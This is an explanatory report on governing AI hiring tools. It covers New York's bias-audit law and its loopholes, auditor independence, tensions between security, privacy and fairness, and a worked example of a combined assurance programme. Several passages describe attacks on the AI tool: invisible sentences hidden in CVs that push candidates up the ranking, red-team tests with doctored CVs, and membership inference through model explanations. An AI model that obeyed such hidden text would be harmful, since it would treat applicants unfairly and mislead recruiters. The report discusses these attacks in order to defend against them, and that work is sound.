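Withholding a bad audit result can make financial sense because the highest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. The study can't show how many employers withheld results for this reason and how many were exempt. The city could find out by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and explain any exemption it claims.

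The sample consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios, so they can differ widely without conflicting. If each audit reported 20 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 38 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also covered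 many more audits.

Applicants could learn very little about the tool from some audits. The law permits test data when an employer lacks enough real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores, which would look fair however biased the tool was.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for sales jobs, but 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for office jobs. In each job, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, yet the pooled rate is 30 per cent for both, giving an impact ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and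 role.

Missing information is the most common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate for any one group lies between two extremes:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

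Both extremes assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower one assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper one that it selected them all. For example, a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 300 women, so the published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the true rate for women could be anywhere from 30 per cent (120 of 400) to 55 per cent (220 of 400). The men's rate would still be 40 per cent, so the ratio could be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.38.

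On this extreme assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the published ratios. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. The second assumption is more plausible, but applicants who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race, so the unknown applicants may differ from the known ones.

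### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

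The Comptroller put much of the blame on the department, whose staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Wright and colleagues put more weight on the law itself, which relies on complaints from people who often can't know that a tool has assessed them. Both accounts can be true, because better call handling would help only the applicants who suspect a breach, and many have no reason to suspect one.

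The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It also has a larger budget and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations, so its November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

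### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses the auditor. Developers that want their models assessed and companies that want a SOC 2 report also choose their own auditors. A company can ask several auditors how they would treat applicants of unknown sex in the audit, then hire the one whose method gives the most favorable result. An auditor with a reputation for strictness may lose business to less strict auditors.

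This is hard to prove in any particular case. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have published only the favourable reports.

The best-known warnings come from financial auditing. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide income, so that description doesn't quite fit the firm as a whole.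 But Enron mattered a great deal to the Houston office that ran the audit, so limits on a firm's total income from one client could miss the partners under the most pressure.

Security audits have failed too. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates, which web browsers use to check a site's identity. Outside auditors had certified that it met the European standard for this work. In 2011, an intruder used its systems to create false certificates, including one for Google, and someone used that certificate to spy on users in Iran. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT found out-of-date software, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined.

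A breach doesn't by itself prove that an audit was poor. The US retailer Target passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers, and its defences could have changed in that time. DigiNotar's audits are harder to excuse because its faults were so basic.

Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more trustworthy. In a study published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and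 the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Even so, New York could try something similar by assigning bias auditors to employers at random and repeating a sample of their calculations.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of frontier developers disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop for the most accommodating auditor.

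### Can an assessor also give advice?

Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to recommend particular solutions, because they would later be auditing their own advice. Kim and colleagues want assessors to give more help than this, which is one reason they distinguish assurance from audit.

Kim and colleagues take the distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting, where, as they describe it, an audit checks a company's records and assurance examines the processes that produced them. Accountants' own standards instead treat an audit of accounts as one kind of reasonable assurance, and the auditor studies the company's internal controls as part of it. Since Kim and colleagues also treat audit as one element of assurance, the disagreement is mostly about words. The choice between checking and advising has larger consequences for a client.

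Their prototype begins with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the managers who commissioned a system to the people it affects. The assessor interviews each group using prepared questions and examines the data, the model and the test results. She then grades the system against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations.

The researchers tried this method on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They reported early evidence that the method is usable in both settings and finds problems specific to each system. They concluded that future versions need more flexibility and more attention to timing.

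The team that designed the method also carried out both assessments, so the trial doesn't show whether other assessors would reach the same conclusions. To test this, two separate teams could assess the same system and compare their grades. Kim and colleagues themselves call for larger and longer studies. A company that wants both advice and an independent opinion can hire one firm to recommend changes and another to assess the result.

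### Who vouches for the auditors?

Security auditors work within institutions that AI auditors mostly lack.

| | Security | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skills | Accountants need a licence to sign SOC 2 reports, and the UK Cyber Security Council sets standards for security specialists | The UK is still developing a skills framework |
| Firms | Accreditation bodies check ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers, and Common Criteria laboratories need a licence | Accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but bias auditors and model evaluators have no comparable general scheme |
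| Methods | Long-established tests and control lists | Some standards for measuring bias and performance, many of them new and little used |

The UK government valued the country's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024, with an estimated 12,500 workers, but its 2025 roadmap describes the quality of the assurance being sold as unclear. None of the existing qualifications in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. Firms mostly trained their auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

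The roadmap also states that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, a figure it attributes to the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The figure refers to possible harm and includes tools other than audits, so it doesn't mean that 38 per cent of audits are harmful, but it is a reason to ask an auditor which metrics she uses.

Ministers prioritised building a profession over accrediting AI assurance services because the services differ so much. One firm may test a model for bias while another reviews a company's policies, and many combine methods to suit each client. A single set of requirements would be hard to write. Certifying particular methods might also imply that experts agree on them when they don't. People's skills are easier to describe, and the government could borrow from existing qualifications in data science, cyber security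 and internal audit. It expects to start with auditors, whose work is better established than the rest of the field, but it thought it too early for a regulator or binding professional standards even for them.

The UK consortium has to map what information different kinds of assessor need from their clients, in addition to working on the voluntary code of ethics and the skills framework. This could help auditors get access, because a firm that knows what an auditor will ask for can prepare the right records and protect the sensitive ones. A register of qualified people may follow.

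This is a reasonable order for improving competence, but it does little about independence. A well-qualified auditor still depends on her client for her fee, and a voluntary code gives her little protection if being strict loses her the client. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the board that the United States set up to oversee accounting firms after Enron. It would inspect auditors' work against government-approved standards and could withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly.

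## Where do the three disciplines work against one another?

Even a competent, independent auditor may ask for something that a company's security staff have good reason to refuse, such as every applicant's ethnicity or a copy of the model. Most of these disagreements concern five subjects.

| Subject | Security staff want | People applying ethics principles want | Assessors want |
|---|---|---|---|
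| Openness | To keep attackers from learning how the tool works | Applicants to know why the tool rejected them | Enough detail to check the company's claims |
| Sensitive data | To hold as little as possible | To correct discrimination, but also to respect privacy | Each applicant's sex, ethnicity and so on |
| Logs | To trace attacks without creating something worth stealing | Applicants to be able to dispute a decision | To reconstruct individual decisions |
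| Updates | To fix weaknesses at once | To avoid new harm to applicants | The tool to stay as it was when they tested it |
| Side effects | A model that resists attack and keeps its training data private | A model that works equally well for every group | Measurements of all these properties on one version |

### Explaining decisions without helping attackers

Suppose the hiring tool rejects an applicant, and the company tells her that two more years of customer service experience would have put her on the shortlist. She can correct a mistake in her record or apply again later. But explanations like this would also help a rival copy the tool.

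Explanations can also reveal whose data trained the model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record works out whether it was in the training set. If the hiring tool learned from past applicants, an employer might use this attack to discover that one of its staff had applied for a job elsewhere. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that explanations calculated by working backwards through a model's layers can leak a significant amount of information about individual training records.

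*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers, with an attack that used only the explanations to identify training images. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of images from outside the training set, a standard version identified only 0.07 to 0.52 per cent of the training images, depending on the explanation method. Guessing would identify 0.1 per cent. A stronger version extracted up to 74.9 per cent more information than earlier research reported, but it let the attacker practise on part of the real training set, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

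The researchers then adjusted the methods' settings or altered the explanations by capping extreme values, removing weak ones and adding random noise. Leakage fell by between 46.5 and 95 per cent, while the explanations' usefulness fell by less than 3.3 per cent on average. Usefulness here means how stable the explanations stay when the image changes slightly, not whether people understand them. There is no mathematical guarantee that the fixes would withstand a better attack.

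Companies often keep more secret than security requires. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the keys. By that principle, a company has little reason to hide that it uses a hiring tool, what the tool is for or how often it makes mistakes. The principle works less well for a learned model, because an attacker who knows its decision rules can exploit them directly. Even so, applicants do no harm by getting a forklift licence because the tool rewards it, and the company should fix a tool that rewards a fashionable phrase.

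The best compromise is layered disclosure. The public gets the tool's purpose, test results and known limitations. Each applicant gets the main reasons for her own result, in words, and a way to dispute it. An assessor gets individual scores and supervised access to the model. The company publishes details of a security weakness only after repairing it, and limits how many explanations one person can request. However, journalists and outside researchers can't check the tool themselves and have to rely on the assessor. Some conflict also remains, because an attacker can learn something about the model from any explanation precise enough to act on.

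### Testing for bias without hoarding sensitive data

A company that never asks about ethnicity can't leak the answers, but it can't compare selection rates between ethnic groups either. In 2019, customers alleged that women got lower limits than men on Apple's credit card. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it didn't know applicants' sex when it made its decisions. That didn't rule out discrimination, because other details can stand in for sex. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but didn't report this until 2021.

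EU data protection law bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare women with men under the ordinary rules, which still require a lawful reason and proper protection.

The EU AI Act originally limited its exception for bias testing to providers of high-risk systems. An employer that rented a hiring tool couldn't use the exception, even though the employer's own choices, such as the cut-off score, can cause bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could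 shut some groups out of public services.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the sensitive data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people, bound by confidentiality, can open the data, and the organisation documents their access.
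- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test of "necessity", but the Council and Parliament both insisted on "strict necessity", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EU data protection authorities had asked for the same in January, as National Law Review reported. Article 4a permits bias testing by the organisations it newly covers but doesn't require it. Article 10 will separately require the provider of a hiring tool to look for bias.

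Two of the six conditions make outside audits harder. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, covers an independent auditor. A company might argue that a contractor working under its instructions isn't another party, but an independent auditor shouldn't work under the company's instructions. The deletion rule prevents anyone from repeating the calculation later with the same data.

A secure test environment solves most of the access problem. The auditor writes the calculation, company staff run it on an isolated server, and the auditor receives only the totals for each group. She can compare these with the tool's records to check that staff didn't leave anyone out. The company keeps the code and the totals after deleting the answers. Setting up and running the environment takes engineering time, and the auditor can't follow up an odd result as freely as she could if she had the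 data.

The conflict is harder to remove for small groups. If only one applicant has a particular ethnicity, the selection rate for that group reveals whether she was selected. The company could withhold totals for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, but then the auditor learns nothing about the smallest minorities. Asking applicants to volunteer their ethnicity is fairer than guessing it from their names, but some won't answer, and missing answers were the most common problem in New York's bias audits.

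### Keeping logs that are useful but not dangerous

Anyone investigating a disputed rejection needs the CV as the applicant submitted it, the model version, the score and the recruiter's response. If the tool is an agent, they also need to know which files it opened and which messages it sent. People can also find incidents that nobody noticed at the time by reviewing old records. OpenAI, for example, documented the Medicare breach only after reviewing past training and evaluation runs.

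The same records are valuable to thieves. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys.

A company may not be able to keep a promise to delete logs either, because a court can order it to preserve them. It can avoid this risk by not recording the text. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but for several months OpenAI did not delete users' conversations as it had promised.

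The EU AI Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, while data protection law requires them to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. These requirements don't contradict each other, because a hiring system's event log, for example, doesn't have to contain a copy of every CV.

A workable compromise is to split the log in two. The long-term part holds an application number, the date, the model version, the score, what the recruiter did, and a hash of the CV. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing a single character of the document changes it. The CV itself stays in the recruitment system. If an applicant complains, an investigator retrieves her CV, recalculates the hash and confirms that the tool scored this document. The other part of the log holds the full text of the model's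 input and output. The company encrypts it, requires two people to open it and deletes it after a short time.

Suppose 50,000 people apply each year. A full-text log that goes back five years would expose 250,000 applications to a thief, while one that goes back 60 days would expose about 8,000. But the shorter log makes late complaints harder to investigate. How long to keep the full text is a trade-off, because nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. Investigators can't recover a deleted CV from its hash, so the company should keep CVs until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed. The two-person rule also slows security staff down during an attack.

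### Updating a tool after the audit

Security staff try to install important fixes quickly. The Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, requires firms to fix serious software flaws within 14 days. A bias audit can take longer than that, and its results describe the version the auditor tested.

A model can change a great deal while keeping the same name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a test that asked whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The June version may have come to favour one of the two answers, but either way, a customer relying on the March result would have been wrong about the June version.

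Much of this conflict disappears if engineers can update the surrounding software without touching the model. A repair to the login page has no reason to change anybody's score. The company can then match the amount of retesting to the kind of change:

| Change | What to test | What happens to the earlier audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to the server or login page | The patch itself, and whether a fixed set of CVs still gets the same scores | It still applies |
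| New instructions, filter or cut-off score | Selection rates for each group, and known attacks | It applies again once the auditor has added the new results |
| Retrained or replaced model | Everything in the original audit | It no longer applies |
| New kind of job or applicant | Whether the original claim makes sense here, then everything | It doesn't cover the new use |
| Urgent fix for an attack in progress | The fixed set of CVs at once, and everything else within, say, two weeks | The company stops relying on it, and recruiters read every rejected CV in the meantime |

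In the last row, the organisation accepts some risk of unfairness to stop a certain attack, and recruiters spend time limiting that risk. Staff should agree on the rules before they need them, because a manager facing a launch date will be tempted to classify a new model as a patch.

A company that rents its model may not know when the model changes. Its contract should name a fixed version and require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for retesting. Staff can also run the fixed set of CVs every night. By the rule of three, a random set of 300 would probably catch a change that affects 1 per cent of CVs. Many models give slightly different answers each time, so staff first have to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

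If the scores shift by more than that, the company should stop citing the audit, return to the old version if it can, and have recruiters read the rejected CVs until the tests are complete. But the supplier will eventually withdraw the old version, which may also have a security weakness that the new one fixes.

The EU's transition rules may also discourage useful updates. A significant design change ends an older hiring tool's exemption from the high-risk duties, so its provider has a reason to put off a redesign that would make it fairer or harder to attack. A patch that leaves the design alone shouldn't end the exemption. The law creates this conflict rather than the technology, so legislators could remove it.

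### When protecting privacy makes a model less fair

The best-studied side effect comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can influence a result. Suppose two training sets, D and D′, differ by one person's record. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for any set S of possible resulting models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, including a person's record can make any outcome up to 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and up to almost 3,000 times as likely if ε is 8. These are worst-case limits, and actual attacks usually achieve much less.

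During ordinary training, each example pushes the model's weights slightly in one direction. DP-SGD, the usual method for private training, caps the size of each push and adds random noise to the total. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested how this affects a group with few examples. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits using only 500 examples of the digit 8, instead of nearly 6,000.

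| | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2, a well-represented digit | 99% | 98% |
| Accuracy on 8, the under-represented digit | 97% | 77% |

A model initially makes larger errors on rare examples, so they produce larger updates to its weights, and the cap removes more of each update. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the noise also easily obscured their effect. The researchers found the same pattern in a model trained to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. The privacy protections reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

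An overall accuracy score can hide a large fall in accuracy for a small group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants, a 20-point fall in accuracy for that group lowers the overall figure by only 0.2 points.

Later research found that the loss is common but not inevitable. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) trained a model on public pictures of everyday objects, then trained it privately on chest X-rays. On one set of X-rays, with ε at 8, the model scored 89.24 per cent on AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, compared with 89.97 per cent for the same model without privacy. On a second set, the gaps between groups defined by age, sex or race were not systematically larger in the private model.

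Public pre-training may not always help. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that, for a simple kind of network, pre-training can produce a worse model than starting from scratch if the public and private data differ too much. The X-ray result shows that even quite different pictures can be similar enough for pre-training to help, but a company can't assume this is true of its own data.

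Choosing training settings specifically for private models does not reliably stop privacy protections from widening the accuracy gap between groups. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. With settings carried over from ordinary training, privacy protections significantly widened the gap on four of them. New settings narrowed the gap on two of those four but removed the added gap on only one. The effect of privacy protections also depended on which gap was measured. On employment data, for instance, they did not change the accuracy gap but widened the difference in how often the model gave each group a positive result. Trying many settings can also leak a little private information.

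More data should also help. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to sample size. Medical researchers working on differential privacy have rarely examined fairness between groups. In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and listed only five that did.

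### Side effects of making a model harder to fool

Adversarial training means training a model on examples of an attack, such as pictures with changes too small for people to notice. It teaches the model to give steady answers around each training example, which can make it easier to tell afterwards that the example was used in training. Identifying training examples in this way is called membership inference. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences of this general kind, and all six increased the risk of membership inference. The attacker's advantage over guessing rose as much as 4.5 times on a set of faces, and 2 and 3.5 times on two other image sets.

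Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy more for some categories than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, used a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of object. After adversarial training, the error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 11.3 to 34.8 per cent for cats and from 1.8 to 6.1 per cent for cars. When the researchers attacked the trained model, it misread 82.7 per cent of cats and 34.3 per cent of cars. These results show that balanced training data does not prevent such differences, but they don't show how a hiring tool would treat women or older applicants, because cats and cars aren't groups of people. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that giving more weight to the weaker categories reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

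Some protections conflict only because one undoes another. A developer may watermark a model by training it to respond oddly to certain inputs, so that stolen copies are easy to identify. Adversarial training tends to remove these odd responses, and the watermark with them. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents a quick check for such conflicts. The check was 90 per cent accurate in predicting whether defences would work together on eight combinations from earlier research, and 86 per cent accurate on 30 new ones. It can help developers choose which combinations to try, but they still need to test the result. *Amulet* (2025) is a software library for measuring these interactions.

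For the hiring tool, the company should first ask whether every protection needs to be built into the model. If outsiders never see scores and can submit only one CV each, membership inference becomes much harder, and the company may be able to train with less noise or none. It can't rely on these limits if it publishes the model or gives copies to customers. In that case, each time it adds a defence, it has to measure accuracy, privacy and resistance to attack on the same version of the model, separately for each group. Collecting more examples from a small group may narrow the gap, but the company would hold more data about the people it is trying to protect.

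## How can one organisation run all three in a single programme?

A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate already has an asset list, supplier reviews, internal audits and people on call for security incidents. It can extend these to ethics and assurance instead of building two more programmes. But some of the new work has no counterpart in security and needs its own tests and decision-makers.

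The employer with the hiring tool holds such a certificate. Its engineers built the tool on a language model the company rents from a supplier. The tool ranks about 50,000 applications a year, and recruiters invite applicants from the top of each list. The company's scores, thresholds and test results below are invented, and another company might reasonably choose different thresholds.

### Listing and classifying the AI systems

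Staff start with the asset list they keep for ISO/IEC 27001 and add every AI system. For each system, they record its purpose, owner, supplier and model version, the data it reads, the people it affects, and what it can do without human approval.

Suppliers sometimes add AI to existing products without telling customers. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan of IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes a software update that adds an AI agent to a familiar product. The company should therefore require suppliers to announce new AI features, and regularly repeat its search for AI.

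Staff may also disagree about what counts as AI. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes such a dispute at the drug company AstraZeneca. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to long-established methods. AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples. Its AI rules don't cover an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis, but they do cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial. By the same reasoning, the employer's programme should cover a spreadsheet formula that hides applicants with under two years' experience, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

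Auditors need a full inventory of projects, not just examples. AstraZeneca's auditors didn't have one, so the business chose which projects they examined in depth, and a manager who makes that choice can leave out the worst project.

Staff then classify each system by its use. AstraZeneca has low, medium and high levels, based on the risks to people and the company and on how much the system decides without human judgement. At the employer, the same rented model might draft meeting notes (low), answer candidates' questions about working hours (medium) and rank applications (high). The EU AI Act also treats recruitment as high-risk, and because the employer built the tool, it will have a provider's duties from December 2027. If a recruiter starts asking the meeting-notes tool which interviewee sounded strongest, staff need to reclassify it.

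### One risk register, with two columns for harm

A risk register lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and who is dealing with it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how technology teams can feed their registers into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends expressing these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks.

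That helps executives divide a budget, but it can hide harm to outsiders, such as a lost interview that costs the company nothing. The register therefore needs separate columns for harm to the company and harm to applicants, here scored from 1 (slight) to 5 (severe):

| Risk | Harm to the company | Harm to applicants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies applicants' files | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
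| Hidden instructions push some CVs up the ranking | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| The tool goes offline for two days | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Managers who act only on averages of 4 or more will deal with the theft and ignore the bias, but they will deal with all four risks if they act on a score of 4 or more in either column. The register also needs a column for likelihood, and the board should see both harm columns rather than a combined score.

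### From risks to requirements

For each risk it decides to treat, the company writes a requirement that somebody can test. Three rows of the table might look like this:

| Requirement | Principle | Measure | Threshold | Owner | Evidence | Standard or law it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair selection | Fairness | Women's selection rate divided by men's, for each job | 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.8 | Head of recruitment | Bias audit of the current version | ISO/IEC 42001; Article 10 of the EU AI Act |
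| Protection of applicant data | Privacy | Time taken to close a leaver's account; attempts that make the tool reveal another applicant's details | One working day; no successes in 300 attempts | Head of information security | Account records; penetration test report | ISO/IEC 27001; Article 15 |
| Resistance to manipulated applications | Robustness | Doctored CVs that reach the shortlist when clean copies don't | No successes in 300 attempts with known attacks | Engineering manager | Red team report, with every attempt counted | ISO/IEC 42001; Article 15 |

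A full table would have similar rows for age, ethnicity and disability. The owner is the person who has to meet the threshold, and somebody else should set it.

Testing against the fairness threshold requires a lot of data. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.9, but the company needs about 900 applicants of each sex before the whole confidence interval is above 0.8. A popular customer service job might attract that many in a few weeks. A specialist job with 20 applicants a week would take about 21 months, by which time the engineers may have replaced the model. For such jobs, the company can pool results from similar jobs, at the risk of hiding a gap in one of them, or have recruiters read every CV.

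Security controls cover only part of the privacy principle. Applicants also need to know what the company does with their details and have some say in it. Version 1.1 of NIST's Privacy Framework (NIST, 2026) is designed for use alongside its Cybersecurity Framework. Two of the Privacy Framework's five parts, "Control" and "Communicate", could help the company find requirements that a security team would overlook.

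For manipulated CVs, the threshold covers only attacks the testers already know. NIST designed the index in its November draft on adversarial machine learning so that readers can refer to particular attacks precisely. If the testers record those references with their results, next year's team can repeat the attacks and add new ones.

### Who sets the thresholds, tests the tool and stops a release?

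The manager who has to deliver the hiring tool, often called the product owner, should answer for how well it works but shouldn't control the tests. The company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | A committee of senior managers, after hearing from lawyers, recruiters and applicants |
| Test the tool | A team under the chief risk officer, with an outside auditor once a year |
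| Stop a release | The head of testing or the head of information security, each acting alone |
| Settle a conflict between requirements | The chief risk officer, with appeal to a committee of the board |
| Overrule a stop | The chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board |

Testers who report to the product owner depend for their pay and promotion on someone who wants to launch on time. Even without falsifying anything, they can choose an easier test or describe a failure as minor. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) similarly argues that an executive who both chooses an AI tool to buy and assesses its risks has a reason to see his own decision as low-risk, and no other department is in a position to challenge him.

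Schellman proposes that security, legal and other departments advise an executive who keeps ultimate accountability. Advice may not be enough, because the executive can ignore it, so the table gives two people the power to stop a release. Bank regulators also expect independent checks. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, includes "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among the 16 components of its framework for examining banks' use of AI.

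Testers who are separate from the engineers know less about the tool and may find a problem only after months of work. They can avoid much of this by working beside the engineers from the start, as long as a different manager decides their pay. A firm too small for all these roles can combine most of them and hire an outside tester.

For version 3 of the hiring tool, the testers report three results:

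- Staff closed every leaver's account on time, and nobody made the tool reveal another applicant's details.
- Of 300 doctored CVs, 4 reached the shortlist when their clean copies didn't.
- The tool selected 240 of 600 men and 170 of 500 women for customer service jobs. The ratio is 0.85, with a confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.99.

The head of testing stops the release because of the second result. Security staff propose rejecting every CV that contains invisible text, but the testers find that some accessible templates contain invisible labels for the screen readers that blind people use, so the rule would shut out some disabled applicants. The chief risk officer decides that the software should delete invisible text and rank what remains. The testers try another 300 doctored CVs and none succeeds.

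The fairness result is inconclusive. If the ratio stayed at 0.85, the company would need about 3,600 applicants of each sex to clear the threshold. The committee should decide beforehand what to do in such cases, because a manager with a launch date to meet will treat an inconclusive result as a pass. Here the rule allows a limited release, in which recruiters read every rejected CV until there is enough data.

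A written power to stop a release matters only if people can use it. OpenAI, for example, acted on its own testers' concerns when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. After a year, the employer can check how often anyone has stopped a release and how often the chief executive has overruled them.

### Monitoring and incidents

Once recruiters are using the tool, the company can use one monitoring system to watch for both attacks and unfairness. Advisera's *How to integrate ISO 42001 and ISO 27001* suggests storing security logs and AI logs together, so that staff can tell whether a strange result came from tampering or from a fault such as bias. It also suggests alerts for both kinds of problem. Security alerts need an immediate response, but the company should base fairness alerts on several months of data.

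Staff and applicants need one place to report anything that looks wrong, because they can't be expected to know whether it is an attack. Suppose a recruiter notices the same odd phrase in the tool's notes on several candidates. Engineers find an invisible sentence in 40 CVs, all made with a template from one website. Security staff add the sentence to the filter and save the logs, which would complete most of their work if this were an ordinary attack.

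But the 40 CVs took places from other applicants. Recruiters have to remove the sentence from those CVs, rank the affected lists again, and invite the people who should have been on them. The company should keep the 40 applicants in the new ranking, because they may not have known what the template contained. A security team's usual incident instructions don't include offering interviews to people who wrongly missed them, so somebody has to add that step.

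EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator, while the AI Act normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident. One event can be both a data leak and a serious incident, so the on-call staff need a short list of questions to work out whom to contact.

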